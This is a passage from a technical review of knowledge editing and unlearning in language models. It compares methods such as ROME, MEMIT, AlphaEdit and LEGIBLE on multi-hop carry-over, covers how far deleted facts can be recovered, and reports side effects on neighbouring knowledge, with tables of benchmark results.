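3. *Written-out reasoning.* The model writes that gelato comes from Portugal, then uses this text to name Portugal's capital. Each step is now a direct question, so the answer is "Lisbon" if the edit works in the wording the model happens to write.

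If the model still answers "Rome" after the edit, it may have memorized the composite fact, or it may have computed the answer from the old country without writing out the steps. An experimenter can test which by inserting a representation of Portugal at the point where the model should have worked out the country. If the model is computing the answer, it should then produce "Lisbon".

### How far edits carry over

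Two benchmarks from 2023 test whether editing a fact also changes the facts that follow from it. Zhong and others built MQuAKE, which asks questions that require chaining two to four facts. They found that edited models could usually state the new fact but failed badly on these questions. Cohen and others built RippleEdits, which tests several kinds of related fact. They found that editing methods did not change related facts consistently, and that putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

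Later results on MQuAKE show the same gap. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, report these scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Each hop asked separately | Whole question |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 73.4% | 8.8% |
| MEMIT | 83.4% | 9.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 75.1% | 10.5% |
| IFMET, which edits early and late layers | 84.6% | 24.5% |
| CaKE | 90.3% | 63.1% |

CaKE, their own method, fine-tunes the model on exercises that require the new fact. For example, if the new fact is that a person is now a citizen of Japan, an exercise states that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model has to give the page for that person's country.

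CaKE's high score overstates how well an edited model can reason from the new fact. In many MQuAKE questions, the edited fact comes last, so the answer is the word that the edit taught the model to say. This was true of 241 of the 300 two-hop cases that Shi tested in Qwen2.5-7B. Plain fine-tuning answered 81 to 89% of such questions correctly across three models. When the edited fact came first and the model had to use it to find another fact, CaKE scored 27% in Qwen2.5-7B and plain fine-tuning scored 30%.

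RippleEdits measures several effects of an edit separately. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports these scores for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on 839 edits from RippleEdits. JNO, the paper's own method, plans the changes to related facts together and rejects about 4% of edits as too risky.

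| Category | What should happen | ROME | AlphaEdit | JNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts implied by the relation change, such as reverse facts | 53.8% | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| Reasoning | Answers to multi-hop questions change | 37.3% | 43.2% | 58.2% |
| Subject aliasing | The edit works with other names for the subject | 58.2% | 62.6% | 73.3% |
| Relation specificity | Other facts about the subject stay the same | 36.1% | 55.7% | 72.4% |
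| Forgetfulness | Earlier answers survive when the edit adds another | 36.1% | 41.4% | 63.8% |

Huang and colleagues tested five editing methods in GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. The first figure probably overstates how far a single edit carries over, because they gave every method a set of related facts to edit along with the main one.

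Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, report separate scores for the two kinds of multi-hop question in RippleEdits. After ROME edits to Llama-2 7B, the model gave the new fact 99% of the time. It correctly answered 20% of the questions that used the new fact to reach another one, and 4% of those that started from another subject and led to the edited one. After MEMIT edits, the scores were 18% and 3%.

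### The second hop needs facts in later layers

Yao and colleagues use the order in which a model does the two hops to explain why prompts that don't name the edited subject are so hard for these methods. Building on *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024), they describe an internal computation in three stages. Early layers work out the bridge at the end of the phrase that describes it, attention in the middle layers carries the bridge to the last token, and later layers look up the second fact there.

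To follow this process, the researchers inserted internal states into another prompt that makes the model put them into words. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge first appeared in layer 6 on average at the end of its description, and in layer 13 at the last token of the original prompt. The final answer appeared around layer 19.

Unedited models often fail two-hop questions too, even when they can recall each fact separately. Yao and colleagues separated two kinds of failure. For some bridges, the model never answered the second hop correctly, whichever question led to it. In these cases, they found the bridge at the last token only 18% of the time, compared with 68% for correct answers. It first appeared at layer 21 on average, probably too late for the remaining layers to use it. For other bridges, the model failed on one question but succeeded on another. In these cases, the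 bridge usually reached the last token, but perhaps too weakly to trigger the second hop.

Copying information within the network could often repair both kinds of failure. When the bridge had not reached the last token, copying it there from its description usually helped most. When it had reached the last token but seemed weak, copying a later state back into an earlier layer usually worked better, because the model then had more layers in which to use the bridge.

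This order predicts which edits should fail. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change early MLP layers, so they should work when the edited fact is the first hop and fail when it is the second. Shi tested AlphaEdit in three models and found this pattern:

| Edited fact | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop only | 58% | 30% | 39% |
| Second hop only | 9% | 6% | 12% |

On a larger set of questions with the edited fact first, AlphaEdit scored 53%, 46% and 48%. The unedited models scored 54%, 51% and 52% on the same questions with their original facts, so the edited fact worked almost as well as the original. AlphaEdit's edits can therefore carry over, despite its low overall score on MQuAKE.

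The failures on the second hop are evidence that a fact can be stored redundantly, with early and late layers each able to supply it. Suppose an edit changes Italy's capital to Milan. If the prompt names Italy, the early layers process the name with the edited weights, and the model answers "Milan". If the prompt refers to Italy only as "the country where gelato originated", the model may not identify the country until after those layers. It would then have to get the capital from later layers, which the edit did not change.

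Another possible explanation is that Italy appears early enough, but in a form whose key hardly overlaps with the key for its name. A single matrix could then store both associations. The scores also don't show how often the failed edits left the old answer in place rather than producing some other wrong answer.

### A fact the model can state but not use

Fine-tuning fails in the opposite way. The model learns to state the new fact almost perfectly but often can't use it as the first hop of a two-hop question. Balesni and others named this the two-hop curse in 2024, and researchers have often treated it as a failure of reasoning. Shi argues that the reasoning works and that the problem is how fine-tuning writes the fact into the model.

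To find which layers use the bridge entity (here, a country) for the second hop, Shi took the unedited model's representation of the correct country from a neutral sentence such as "This is about Portugal" and inserted it at the end of the phrase describing the country. In Qwen2.5-7B, this helped in layers 2 to 10 but hardly at all in late layers. Blocking attention to the bridge from layer 24 onwards preserved 99% of correct answers, so the model had already retrieved the bridge information by then.

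Fine-tuning usually does not put the new entity in the state that the second hop reads. At layer 24, this state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and 38% afterwards. The model could say "Portugal" when asked directly, but in most cases the state was still closer to Italy. In other cases, the model gave the bridge entity as the final answer. For example, after an edit that made the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, it named "Latvia" as the official language of her country.

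Correcting this one state fixed many answers. When Shi replaced the bridge with the unedited model's representation of the new entity, accuracy on fill-in questions in the edited Qwen2.5-7B models rose from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting a representation of the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

Shi then built this correction into training. The method, LEGIBLE, adds the following term to the usual fine-tuning loss:

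$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\|h_t - e_t\|^2}{\|e_t\|^2}$$

Here $h_t$ is the edited model's state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of origin of gelato", and $e_t$ is the original model's state at "Portugal" in the neutral sentence. Both states come from layer $t$, where the second hop finishes reading the bridge. Another term keeps the same phrase unchanged for three other subjects. The training includes no multi-hop questions.

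The table shows accuracy on 213 questions where the edited fact is the first hop. The first row gives accuracy on the same questions with the original facts.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

The gain also appeared on Balesni and others' benchmark, which links invented people to real entities. Llama 3 8B answered 49% of its two-hop questions correctly after training with LEGIBLE, compared with 17% after plain fine-tuning. When the question named the real entity directly, the model scored 67%, so it would have missed about a third of the questions even with a perfect first hop.

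A control supports this explanation. When Shi kept the rest of the method the same but pulled the bridge towards the direction that makes the model *output* the new entity, accuracy fell to between 22% and 23%, below plain fine-tuning.

However, LEGIBLE preserved only 66% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers about the same relation for other subjects, compared with 98% for AlphaEdit. The table's scoring is also generous, because it counts an output as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it. Under a stricter score that rejects answers naming the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE scored 50%, the unedited model 35% and fine-tuning 15%.

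### Are composites stored separately?

Shi's results greatly weaken the argument that when an edit doesn't carry over to a composite fact, the model must store that fact separately. If a model had memorized that the capital of gelato's country is Rome, changing only the country should leave that answer in place. But LEGIBLE changed most such answers without training on the second fact or the composite, so the model must have been able to look up the second fact from the new bridge entity.

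Memorized composites may still exist alongside this computation. Inserting a new bridge can overwrite information about gelato that a memorized composite would need, and training with LEGIBLE could have a similar effect. Shi also replaced the subject of some questions with one that has a different bridge, and the unedited model still gave the original answer 7.9% of the time. These answers were probably guesses based on the rest of the question. An association specific to gelato would not produce them, so this test can't measure how common memorized composites are.

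The results are also evidence that the *edited* fact is stored redundantly. After fine-tuning, the model can state the new country while its middle layers still represent the old one. Fine-tuning has evidently added a way to produce the new answer without removing the old association.

### Deleting a fact that other facts imply

Dependence between facts creates a different problem for unlearning. If a model no longer gives a fact but still gives others that imply it, anyone can work the deleted fact out. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, therefore define *deep unlearning* as removing enough facts that the target no longer follows from what remains. Let $K$ be the facts the model knows, $U$ the facts removed, and $\Omega$ everything that a set of rules $R$ can deduce from a set of facts. Deep unlearning of $k$ requires

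$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

In one example, the fact to be deleted is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also stores the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier, and under one of the rules, a husband's child is also his wife's child. Deleting only the first fact therefore doesn't stop someone from deducing it by asking about Xavier.

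Deleting the fact about Wyatt's father as well might not be enough. Suppose the model also knows that Xavier's child is Wyatt and that Xavier's wife is Camila, and the rules can reverse both relations. The fact about Wyatt's father can then be deduced again. The two smallest sets of deletions that work are the target plus both statements linking Xavier to Wyatt, and the target plus both statements linking Xavier to Camila. Deleting one statement from each pair would fail, because the remaining two would restore the deleted facts.

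Wu and colleagues taught four models 400 family relationships and 300 other details about 100 invented people. With 48 rules, one relationship can be deduced from others. Deep unlearning means removing a fact along with enough others that it can no longer be deduced, and for a single fact this could require removing more than 10 facts. Most facts had between 6 and 17 minimal sets of facts to remove, meaning sets from which no member can be left out.

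Researchers tested four unlearning methods on 55 facts, one at a time. No method could remove at least 80% of a minimal set of facts whose removal would prevent the target from being deduced, while preserving at least 80% of the other facts. In Llama 3 8B, the best method preserved 74% of the other facts when it removed 80% of a minimal set, so deleting one fact also removed roughly 180 others. Removing 80% might still not prevent the deduction, because a single remaining member of a minimal set can be enough to restore the target.

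The benchmark is somewhat too demanding because its published rules treat a child's husband or wife as another child, so they can require deletions that ordinary family relationships would not. The definition concerns what someone could deduce from the model's answers, not how the model stores facts, so a database with exactly one record for each fact would have the same problem.

Real facts often support each other less strictly. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, took facts from YAGO, a database based largely on Wikipedia, and selected 200 that each of two models knew. After unlearning, they collected related facts that each model still seemed to know and asked another language model to judge how strongly these supported the fact that was meant to be forgotten. In most tests, taking the related facts into account lowered measured forgetting by at least 20%.

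For example, one model's confidence that B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto fell sharply. But the model still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties, and linked that company to Brookfield Place as its owner. The judge inferred the deleted fact from these two links, which make it more plausible but don't imply it, since a company can own buildings by many architects. The evaluation therefore measures how well someone could guess a deleted fact, which matters for privacy but is a weaker standard than deduction.

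### Cutting the supporting paths

Deleting every fact that supports the target may destroy a lot of unrelated knowledge, so Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, look for a less destructive set of deletions. Their method searches the model for chains of facts that lead from the target's subject to its attribute and discards chains that don't support the target. It then finds a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose deletion breaks every remaining chain. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it.

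Take the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings in the *Harry Potter* books. Suppose a model has these invented confidences in related facts:

| Fact | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.9 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.7 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.8 |
| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.9 |
| Arthur and Molly are married | 0.9 |

Deleting the facts about who Ron's parents are carries a penalty of 1.6, compared with 1.7 for Ginny's parents. Deleting Arthur as Ginny's father and Molly as Ron's mother carries a penalty of only 1.5, but leaves a chain from Ron through Arthur and Molly to Ginny. Breaking that chain as well would raise the penalty to 2.4, so the solution with the lowest penalty is to make the model forget both of Ron's parents.

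Wang and colleagues tested the method on 100 *Harry Potter* facts in each of two models. These are the results with NPO, a standard unlearning method:

| Facts deleted | Qwen3.5-27B: supporting chains weakened | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma 4 31B: supporting chains weakened | Gemma 4 31B: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 79% | 89% | 57% | 90% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 97% | 65% | 100% | 0% |
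| Targets and minimum cut | 93% | 78% | 70% | 90% |

Gemma's complete forgetting in the middle row is meaningless, because the model also scored zero on a test of general reasoning. The minimum cut avoided this collapse and weakened more chains than deleting the targets alone. But the scores are averages over chains, and one intact chain may be enough to recover a fact. The search also misses some chains. It found 1,376 valid ones in Gemma, while a search of a reference graph built from the books found 2,794.

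### Rules and their instances

A rule has a consequence for every case it covers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, studied 200 rules from mathematics and physics, each in three forms. One edit changes the geometric mean of two numbers from $\sqrt{ab}$ to $\sqrt{a+b}$. The model should then give the new formula, describe it in words, and answer 5 for the numbers 16 and 9, where the original rule gives 12.

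They used causal tracing to find the MLP layers that mattered most for each form:

| Model | Formulas and descriptions | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Layers 2–4 | Layers 13–15 |
| Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B | Layers 3–5 | Layers 12–14 |
| Llama 3 8B | Layers 7–9 | Layers 15–16 |

The editing method makes one change in the early layers for formulas and descriptions, and another in the middle layers for instances. Averaged over the four models, it beat the strongest alternative by 50 percentage points on consistency across these three forms and by 14 points on applying the new rule to numbers.

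The gain fits the tracing results, but it may not come only from the choice of layers, because the new method edited the three forms together while the alternative methods edited each form independently. Comparing the new method with a version that makes the same edits in a single group of layers would isolate the effect of layer choice.

The different layers also don't show that a model stores each rule several times. A numerical instance requires a calculation as well as the rule, so the middle layers may matter because they apply a formula that earlier layers supplied. A more direct test would be to edit only the formula and then ask about new numbers. If the answers followed the new formula, the model would be computing instances from the same stored rule. If they didn't, the model might have a separate association for instances, or it might have learned to state the new formula but not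 to use it, as happens with fine-tuned facts.

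## Editing and deletion trials: what a targeted change leaves behind

Changing one layer often changes the model's answer, even if several routes through the network can each help to recall the fact. This is partly because an edit can override the old fact without removing it.

In an invented network, three routes add 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 to the logit of "Italy". A rival answer, "Spain", has a logit of 1.2, and "India", the answer an editor wants, has a logit of 0.

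| Change | Italy | Spain | India | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 1.2 | 0 | Italy |
| Cut the largest route | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0 | Italy |
| Cut the two largest routes | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 | Spain |
| Add 6 to India | 4.5 | 1.2 | 6.0 | India |
| Add 6 to India, but the context halves the addition | 4.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | Italy |
| Subtract 4 from Italy after the routes meet | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | Spain |

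Cutting the largest route leaves "Italy" well ahead. An editor has to find and cut the two larger routes to change the answer, and even then the third still carries the fact. Adding 6 to "India" changes the answer immediately but leaves all three routes as they were. This overrides the fact without erasing it, which would require removing what the routes contribute. The last row shows the equivalent for unlearning. The model no longer outputs "Italy", but undoing one subtraction would bring the answer back without retraining.

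### Hidden facts after ROME and MEMIT edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether real edits override the old fact without erasing it. They reasoned that if the edit leaves the old fact in place, damaging the edit should bring that fact back.

ROME produces a different edited matrix for each fact. Holmov and colleagues trained a single mask to use on every edit. The mask is a grid of ones and zeros, the same size as the matrix, that sets some of the edited weights to zero. They trained it to make the old answer more probable than the new one, remove only about 10% of the weights, and keep the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model. They trained on 3,000 ROME edits to CounterFact facts from ten relations and tested on 1,700 other edits from the same relations. For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts at once and masked only the last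 of the edited layers.

| Edit and model | Weights removed from the layer | Old answer beats new one | Top answer same as before editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

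On the test edits, the old answer beat the new one at most 7.2% of the time without the mask. On ROME edits from ten relations excluded from the mask's training, the mask restored the old preference in 77% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama. The mask was not trained on these facts, so it could hardly have supplied the old answers itself, and the edited models must still have held them in some form.

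Even before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer an average probability of only 4.5%, and the reported figure for Llama is about 0.002%. In many cases, then, the mask restored a weak preference for the true answer over an arbitrary false one, not the ability to state the fact.

The experiment also doesn't show where the old fact survived. ROME adds a matrix to the original weights, so the edited layer still contains them, and the mask leaves most of them in place. The old answer could come from other layers, or from the edited layer once the addition stops working. When Holmov and colleagues tried simpler pruning, removing whole columns or neurons, they had to remove 90 to 100% of the matrix to reverse 90% of the edits. If that also holds when the removed weights are set to zero, and not just when they return to their old values, the other layers must have favoured the old answer on their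 own.

### Does attention suppress the old fact?

Holmov and colleagues also propose a mechanism, using the logit lens to measure how much each layer adds to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the layer edited by ROME added 4.55 to the new answer, about 35 times what it added to the true answer in the unedited model. Later attention layers also added much more to the new answer than they normally add to a true one. In Llama, the edited layer's contribution grew only modestly, and the attention contributions rose sharply in layers 19 to 21. MLPs above the edited layer mostly contributed about as much as usual. The mask removed the rise in attention contributions in both models.

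Holmov and colleagues conclude that later layers attend too strongly to the edited representation, and that this "overattention" keeps the old fact from reaching the output. But they measured what the attention layers add to a logit, which depends on both how strongly a head attends to a token and what it copies from there. If the edit writes a larger vector at the subject, a head that attends as before will add more to the new answer's logit. Only a change in attention would take weight away from other tokens. Wang and others (2025), whom they cite, did find excessive attention to edited subjects, so their explanation is plausible. Their own measurements are stronger evidence that the edit outweighs the old fact than that attention blocks it.

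Cao and colleagues compared each layer's contributions before and after successful edits in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B. Like Holmov and colleagues, they found that attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new answer. But support for the old answer fell in both the attention layers and the MLPs, which is hard to reconcile with the MLPs working as they did before the edit. Cao and colleagues saw similar shifts when they only put the new fact in the prompt, which changes no weights and so can't erase anything. A fall in support for the old answer during a run is therefore not a sign of erasure.

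In a final test, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask on while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They infer that edits need the masked weights, though more than a third succeeded without them. Repeating the test with a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from damaging the matrix in general.

### Old answers that return in context

An overridden fact should come back whenever something weakens the new signal, as in the fifth row of the invented example. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the old one when other text comes before the prompt. For that text, they used a summary of the old answer's Wikipedia article, repetitions of the old answer, or a question that mentions it.

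After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to every plain prompt in the CounterFact test. After the Wikipedia summary, it returned to the old answer in 73% of cases, compared with 55% for ROME and 53% for MEMIT. With the question, the rate was between 34% and 39% for all three methods.

Xie and colleagues built the test set by applying ROME, MEMIT and an older method, then keeping the cases in which the old answer returned. The percentages therefore describe edits already known to be vulnerable with at least one method, and are not failure rates for edits in general.

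A simpler explanation than a hidden fact is that the model may copy the old answer from the prompt, since all three kinds of text bring it up. Some internal evidence supports this. At the subject's last token, the old answer ranked below the new one throughout the early layers, so the added text did not seem to revive the old fact where models usually retrieve it. Instead, a few attention heads in late layers boosted the old answer at the prompt's last token. Zeroing these heads in Llama after ROME edits lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%.

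Xie and colleagues argue that the heads hold the old knowledge, because directions in their output matrices decode to the old answer. But a head that copies names would look similar when copying the old answer. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by putting the same text before a question to which the old answer was never correct. If the model gives that answer just as often, copying is enough to explain the result.

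### Looking for what deletion leaves

A model that no longer states a fact may still store it, so deletion needs a stricter test of success. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should reserve the word "unlearning" for making a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the chosen data. This standard is hard to apply to facts that appear in many documents. A model retrained without one document that gives the location of the Colosseum, for example, would still learn it from the others. The comparison model must never have been trained on the fact, which in practice usually means using invented facts.

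In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) counted a deletion as failed if the answer appeared among 20 candidates obtained from the model, because a phone number is hardly private if it is one of a handful of guesses. They used ROME to make GPT-J give a meaningless reply in place of a known fact. Candidates decoded from intermediate layers included the deleted answer up to 38% of the time, and replies to reworded questions included it 29% of the time. Some of these matches are luck rather than leftover knowledge, since 20 guesses at a language or a country will sometimes include the right one.

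Their results also show that replacing an answer with a false one can leave the old answer recoverable much more often than replacing it with a meaningless one. When ROME inserted a false answer, the old answer was among the candidates from intermediate layers in 99% of the CounterFact cases. On a second dataset the figure was only 21%, so this difference depends heavily on the facts being edited.

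Traces of a fact in a layer don't prove that anyone could make the model use it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested more directly whether unlearned facts can be recovered. They chose facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made Llama 3 8B unlearn them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Since the retraining facts contain no information about the test facts, any knowledge of the test facts that returns must have remained in the weights.

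They divided the unlearned model's accuracy after this retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in ordinary pretraining, the ratio was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods they tried. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing alone would also give a ratio well above zero, but far below 88%.

Invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning, gave a different result. The ratio was below 35% with two of the three methods. Guessing among four options gives at least 25% on this scale, so the model can have retained little of what it was taught. Trials that use newly taught facts may make unlearning look more thorough than it is for facts learned in pretraining.

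Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) later applied such tests on a larger scale in *Measure, Don't Optimize*. They examined 398 public models that had unlearned invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, using eight methods. For questions on which a model no longer named the author, they checked whether the name was still among the ten strongest words decoded from its middle and later layers. On their scale, a model that never learned about the authors scores 0 and the model before unlearning scores 1. The median score was 0.69, and the names were more accessible in 85% of the models than in the one that never learned them. Scores varied widely by method, with a median of 0.00 for NPO and 1.00 for a method that trains the model to say it doesn't know.

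Song and colleagues then retrained some of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the rest. Models with more residual access recovered in fewer steps (rank correlation −0.70) and recovered somewhat more (correlation 0.35). Among models that had passed TOFU's forgetting test, the correlation between residual access and the amount recovered was only 0.18.

A low score can also be misleading. When Song and colleagues trained models to score lower on this test, the names became harder for the test to detect, and the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55. But the share of answers that came back after retraining rose from 28% to 39%.

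Other recent studies also found that unlearning commonly leaves knowledge behind. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that six methods tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model broadly. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) recovered unlearned facts through direct questions. For five methods, multi-hop questions recovered them even more often in most of the models tested.

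Recovered accuracy is harder to interpret when the recovery uses internal states from the original model. *Representational Inertia* (2026) copied such states into a model that had unlearned a topic with RMU, a method that disrupts the activations on chosen topics. Copying at layer 6 restored the original accuracy, even though two of the altered layers still ran afterwards. As the paper points out, the copied states may have supplied the knowledge. The result shows that the later layers will pass the knowledge on, which is itself a weakness, but not that the unlearned model had kept it.

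### Weak optimization, narrow prompts or duplicate storage?

Knowledge may remain after a deletion because the deletion was too weak or covered too few phrasings of the question, so its survival alone doesn't prove that models store facts more than once.

*Weak optimization* clearly matters. Song and colleagues compared models trained with the same deletion method at different settings, and sorted them with a patching test that estimates how deeply a deletion reaches. After retraining, 80% of the tested answers returned in the shallow gradient-difference models and 2.5% in the deep ones. For RMU, the figures were 69.5% and 0%. The deep gradient-difference models also scored better on general usefulness than the shallow ones. If these facts had backup copies, a thorough run of an ordinary method removed or disabled those too.

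But these were facts about invented authors, taught by fine-tuning. For pretrained facts, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%. Even then, RMU had not erased the dates it targeted, since accuracy on them was still high after retraining.

Some failures occur because the change was made with too narrow a range of prompts. When Patil and colleagues added reworded questions to the deletion, it protected against only those wordings, and other wordings still recovered the answer 29% of the time, as often as before. A more aggressive deletion protected better but lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by almost 28 points. In Deeb and Roger's trials, gradient difference worked best when the unlearning, the retraining and the test all used the same multiple-choice format.

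This explanation can overlap with duplicate storage, though. Elhelo and colleagues found that different question formats rely partly on different components. If the same is true of different wordings, an edit that misses a wording may also miss some of the components the model uses to recall the fact.

The most useful trial on duplicate storage controlled where the model stored the facts. Deeb and Roger froze the upper half of the layers and taught the model invented birthdays until it reached 98% accuracy, so the new information had to go into the lower half. They then froze the lower half instead, so only the upper layers could change, and made the model unlearn some of the birthdays. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on other birthdays quickly brought it back to 83%.

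The residue in this trial can't come from a second copy in the upper layers, because the model had only one store, in its lower half, and learned to block that store's output. A fact that survives unlearning therefore doesn't prove duplicate storage, since a block in higher layers can produce the same result. The trial doesn't show that unlearning usually works this way, because blocking was the only possible change once the lower layers were frozen.

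Song and colleagues have some evidence that blocking is common. Their score helped predict how much a model would recover, but it was little or no better than chance at predicting *which* facts would return (0.50 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). If each fact depended on its own surviving copies, the facts with the clearest traces should return first. A shared block fits the pattern better, because retraining on a few authors would lift it for all of them. Alternatively, the score may be too crude for single facts.

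None of these trials rules out duplicate copies of a fact. The best evidence for such copies is still that edits to early layers tend to fail when the edited fact is the second hop of a question. A direct test would take a model whose answer has been successfully edited and replace the edited layers' outputs with those they produce for a different subject. If the model then produces the old answer, the other layers are enough to produce it. If it doesn't, but the mask of Holmov and colleagues still restores the answer, the old fact probably survived inside the edited layers.

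Nor can an editor rely on causal tracing to find a better layer, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* showed.

### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

An edit may leave too much of the old fact, and it may also disturb facts that nobody meant to change. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this second problem in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, using a small world where they knew every fact. It has 2,048 entities arranged in three different circles. Each fact identifies the entity that is one to four places ahead of or behind another in a given circle. A two-layer transformer trained on walks through these circles recalled 94 to 99% of the facts, and its internal representations of the entities formed rings.

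Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to move a single entity's neighbour to a new place. To measure the effect on the rings, they calculated the distance between the representations of every pair of entities, before and after the edit:

$$R = \frac{\|D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}\|}{\|D_{\text{before}}\|}$$

$D$ is the table of all these distances, and $R$ is zero if none of them changes. The results below are for relations the edit was supposed to preserve.

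| How far the edit moves the answer | 1 place | 2 places | 3 places | 4 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion, $R$ | 1.8 | 20.8 | 25.3 | 27.3 |
| Accuracy lost, in percentage points | 1.9 | 66.7 | 75.5 | 75.4 |

Moving the answer by one place did little harm, but moving it by two destroyed the ring and most of the model's knowledge. Edits that corrected the model's own mistakes also lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. Across those edits, the distortion explained about 90% of the variance in lost accuracy.

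Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering and suggest that it causes the loss. The rank-one formula allows a simpler explanation, in which moving an answer further round the circle takes a larger edit, and larger edits disturb other facts more. The larger edit would then damage both the ring and the answers, without one having to cause the other. Comparing edits of equal size that move the answer by different distances would help to decide between these explanations.

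A single edit also does less damage in larger models than in the small model. In GPT-2 XL, one ROME edit barely affected answers about similar subjects. To look for shattering in Llama 3 8B, Nishi and colleagues made 36 edits to facts about the order of the months. As they shifted the edited answers further from the correct month, from one month away to three, the ring of months became more distorted and the model's score on a reasoning test fell gradually.

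The effects of editing and unlearning may spread differently. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared one method of each in 13 models. Edits often altered related facts by mistake, especially edits to broad concepts, while unlearning usually failed to spread beyond its target. The unlearning method taught the model a replacement fact, so the comparison provides little evidence about plain deletion.

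### Five layers that do harm only together

Methods such as MEMIT spread an edit over several layers, which makes their side effects harder to trace. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then tested 174 facts that none of the edits were about. For each fact, Anand gave the model a passage that contradicted its answer from memory and measured how strongly it preferred the passage's answer. In the unedited model, this preference varies widely from fact to fact. If it varies less, the model distinguishes less between cases where it should rely on its memory and cases where it should rely on the passage.

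MEMIT reduced the spread to 62% of its original size, while accuracy on the general exam MMLU fell only from 62.8% to 60.5%. Random weight changes that lowered MMLU accuracy more barely changed the spread, so general damage does not explain the reduction well. On questions the model had to answer using retrieved documents, some of them misleading, its accuracy fell from 59% to 45% after the edit.

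MEMIT changed one matrix in each of five layers. Anand saved the five changes and added them to the original model in different combinations.

| Changes applied | Spread, relative to the unedited model |
|---|---|
| Any one layer | 0.97–1.03 |
| Any four layers | 0.79–0.85 |
| All five layers | 0.62 |

Changing any one of the five layers alone had no noticeable effect, so testing them one at a time would have suggested that each change was harmless. Changing all five together produced a reduction of 0.38, compared with about 0.03 for the sum of their separate effects. Leaving out any one of the five changes undid about half of the harm.

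The pattern could arise even if the layers have no special roles. MEMIT divides the intended change among the layers, so applying one layer's part resembles applying a fraction of the whole edit. If the harm grew with the cube of that fraction, one-fifth of the edit would do less than 1% of the full edit's harm and four-fifths would do 51%, which is close to what Anand found. Scaling all five changes down together would test this. If the harm followed the same curve, the total amount of change would matter more than which layers contain it.

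Some of the other edited models did much worse. After 1,000 edits with published settings, three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried scored no better than guessing on MMLU. AlphaEdit in Qwen, for example, scored 27.5% on questions with four options. In all of these runs, every edit still tested as successful.

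## Training experiments: confining knowledge to chosen parts

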